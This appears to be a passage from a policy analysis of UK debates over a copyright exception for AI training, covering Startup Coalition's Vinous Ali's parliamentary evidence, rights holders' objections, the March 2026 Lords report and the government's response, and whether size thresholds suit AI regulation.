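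### Vinous Ali's evidence

In February 2025, Ali appeared before the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, whose *Oral evidence* (2025) records her appearance. On 9 December she appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, whose transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), gives the fuller account of her case.

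She asked for a broad copyright exception that covered commercial use. She said that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the facts in it, and that training a model is learning from material on a large scale. She was comfortable with legal scrutiny of what a model produces.

Ali argued that most licensing deals were between large publishers and large AI developers, for undisclosed sums that a startup could not match. Some startups had approached smaller rights holders instead but received no reply, because those rights holders were waiting for offers from bigger companies. She also pointed to university researchers, who can use the research exception only until they try to turn their work into a business.

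Copyright is national, so a British restriction does not stop a company from training a model in the United States and selling access to it in Britain. Ali gave the example of Stability AI, a British company that Getty Images had sued. She said the claim failed partly because Stability had shown that none of the training took place in Britain. She acknowledged that American courts were still deciding how far their own law allows such training.

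She also opposed detailed disclosure of training data. There is no register of copyright works to check the data against, and she said that storing billions of items in searchable form would cost startups too much. She called robots.txt, the file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website to avoid, too crude for opt-outs because it can only allow or refuse crawling. Better standards were coming, but she did not want the government to wait for them before creating an exception. This put her closer to option 2 than Antony Walker of techUK, who sat beside her and defended option 3.

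The peers raised objections. Jim Knight, a Labour peer, said that human learning is not free either, since someone has usually paid for the book or newspaper. Viscount Colville, who works in television, said lawyers had told the committee that building a training database involves making copies. He added that broadcasters have to clear the rights to their material even when doing so is complicated.

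Matthew Sinclair of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many of the largest AI developers, accepted the point about copies and said it was why an exception was needed. If copyright did not restrict the copying involved in machine learning, a new exception would not be needed, so Ali's comparison with human learning is better understood as a reason to change the law than as a description of it.

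Sinclair said an exception would be worth £1 billion to £2 billion of AI investment a year, or 20 to 40 per cent of the British total, an estimate from a study commissioned by the CCIA. Ali said that IT and computing services made up about 40 per cent of the creative industries' own £124 billion estimate of their value, so the two sectors should not be set against each other. However, a software company in that 40 per cent may own valuable copyright and not want others to train on its code.

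In its *Written evidence (AIC0012)* to the same inquiry, Microsoft also asked for a commercial exception and opposed disclosure of individual sources. This overlap makes copyright a poor test of Startup Coalition's independence. But the price of licences, which Ali complained about, is a real concern for startups, and requiring licences would, if anything, give Microsoft an advantage over smaller competitors.

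### Rights holders and the government's decision

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, which has more than 70 members from the creative industries and some from AI businesses, argues that the existing law is clear and that developers should buy licences. Its *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) reported that 58.1 per cent of members of the Association of Photographers said they had lost work to generative AI, with an average loss of £14,400 per photographer. The coalition complained that the photographers whose pictures trained the models had received nothing, but it did not object to businesses using AI in place of a photographer.

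An exception would also weaken rights holders in negotiations. A publisher can charge for training data because a developer who copies it without permission risks a lawsuit. Without that risk, the developer has less reason to pay. Under option 3, the publisher could opt out and then offer a licence, but an illustrator whose work appears on hundreds of other people's websites would find it hard to opt out everywhere.

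The technology groups replied that British creators gain nothing if training moves abroad. Sinclair said he knew of no evidence that Japan's exception had harmed its creative industries. Walker cited a list of 36 significant licensing deals in the past year, most in the United States, as a sign that permissive rules and paid licences can coexist. But about 20 significant American lawsuits were under way at the same time, and some developers may have paid because they feared losing in court.

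The location argument also presents a problem for both sides. A British licensing rule does not restore work that a photographer loses to a model trained in California, and a British startup can already build a product on that model without training its own. Ali told the peers that British companies were most likely to succeed at this "application layer" and had only "an outside chance" of producing the next OpenAI. On that view, an exception would mainly help the smaller group of companies that train or adapt models in Britain.

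The Lords committee sided with the rights holders in its report of 6 March 2026, calling weakening copyright a "poor bet" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse*, 2026). It wanted the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to build a "licensing-first" system (Broadcast, *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee calls for a number*). It also wanted developers to have a legal duty to be transparent (PPC Land, *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze*, 2026). techUK (2026) disagreed with the recommendations and said that clearer rules on text and data mining would attract investment.

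The government published its own report later that month, dropping its preference for option 3 and adopting none of the others. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said there was no consensus and that it was uncertain how much investment a reform would bring. It promised to gather more evidence, develop best practice on transparency with industry, and not intervene in the licensing market for now. This left Startup Coalition without its commercial exception and rights holders without a transparency law. Four months later Burnham broke up the department, so the promised work passed to other ministers.

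### When rules cost small companies more

The 12 Principles and Ali's evidence both argue that rules cost small companies proportionately more than large ones. This is true of fixed costs. A fixed £200,000 bill for lawyers and record-keeping is 10 per cent of a £2 million annual budget but 0.02 per cent of a £1 billion one. The argument is much less true of costs that rise with sales, since a licence fee of 2 per cent of revenue takes the same share from both companies.

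Ali's objection to licensing is therefore partly to how publishers now sell licences, in large private deals. Collective licensing, in which one body sells rights for many creators, could address part of this objection if fees depended on revenue. Walker suggested it at the hearing as a way to include small companies and individual creators.

Surveys provide some evidence that regulation burdens small technology companies. In one trade group's survey, a third of developers at small European companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60 per cent had not, according to Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The survey doesn't show that regulation favours big companies, because it compared small European companies with small American ones rather than with big European ones.

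Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), which covered startups and investors in several European countries, found that exempting companies below a certain size is less helpful than it sounds. Startups intend to grow, so they have to plan for the full rules from the beginning or redo the work later.

How serious that problem is depends on the rule. A company that kept no record of its training data may be unable to reconstruct one after crossing the threshold, but it can start writing annual reports then. For duties like annual reporting, an exemption followed by a year or two to prepare would remove most of the burden.

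A size threshold works best when the harm also depends on size, as with the market power of an app store. It works badly when a few people can do a lot of damage, as when a company with 15 staff sells hospitals software that misses tumours. Parliament faced this problem with the Online Safety Act, when peers objected that small forums encouraging suicide could escape the strictest duties.

For advanced AI, a company's number of employees is an especially poor guide to danger. Clifford's test, whether a system has dangerous capabilities, is better in principle but harder to apply, because someone has to test the model first. LawAI (2025), an American legal research group commenting on proposals in California, recommended using training computing power as a first filter, alongside capability tests and lighter duties for some developers. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fixed limit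 goes out of date as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Ali herself told the Lords that the cost of building models was falling.

With a threshold like that, few British startups would have had direct duties under the bill Kyle described in 2024. Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, made a similar point about the new safety institutes in Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes*. He said the institutes were concerned with models that cost hundreds of millions of pounds or more to train, which were "not the preserve of startups". The burden on small companies is therefore a good reason to object to detailed disclosure by every developer, but a weak argument against safety tests for the few companies at the frontier.

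Such tests could still affect startups indirectly, because many of them build on the large companies' models and would suffer if a developer delayed a release in Britain or withdrew a model. Ali raised a related worry that a startup might be liable for the contents of a model that someone else had trained in the United States and that the startup could not inspect. A rule requiring the large developer to share its test results with customers might help, but an exemption for small companies would not solve the problem.
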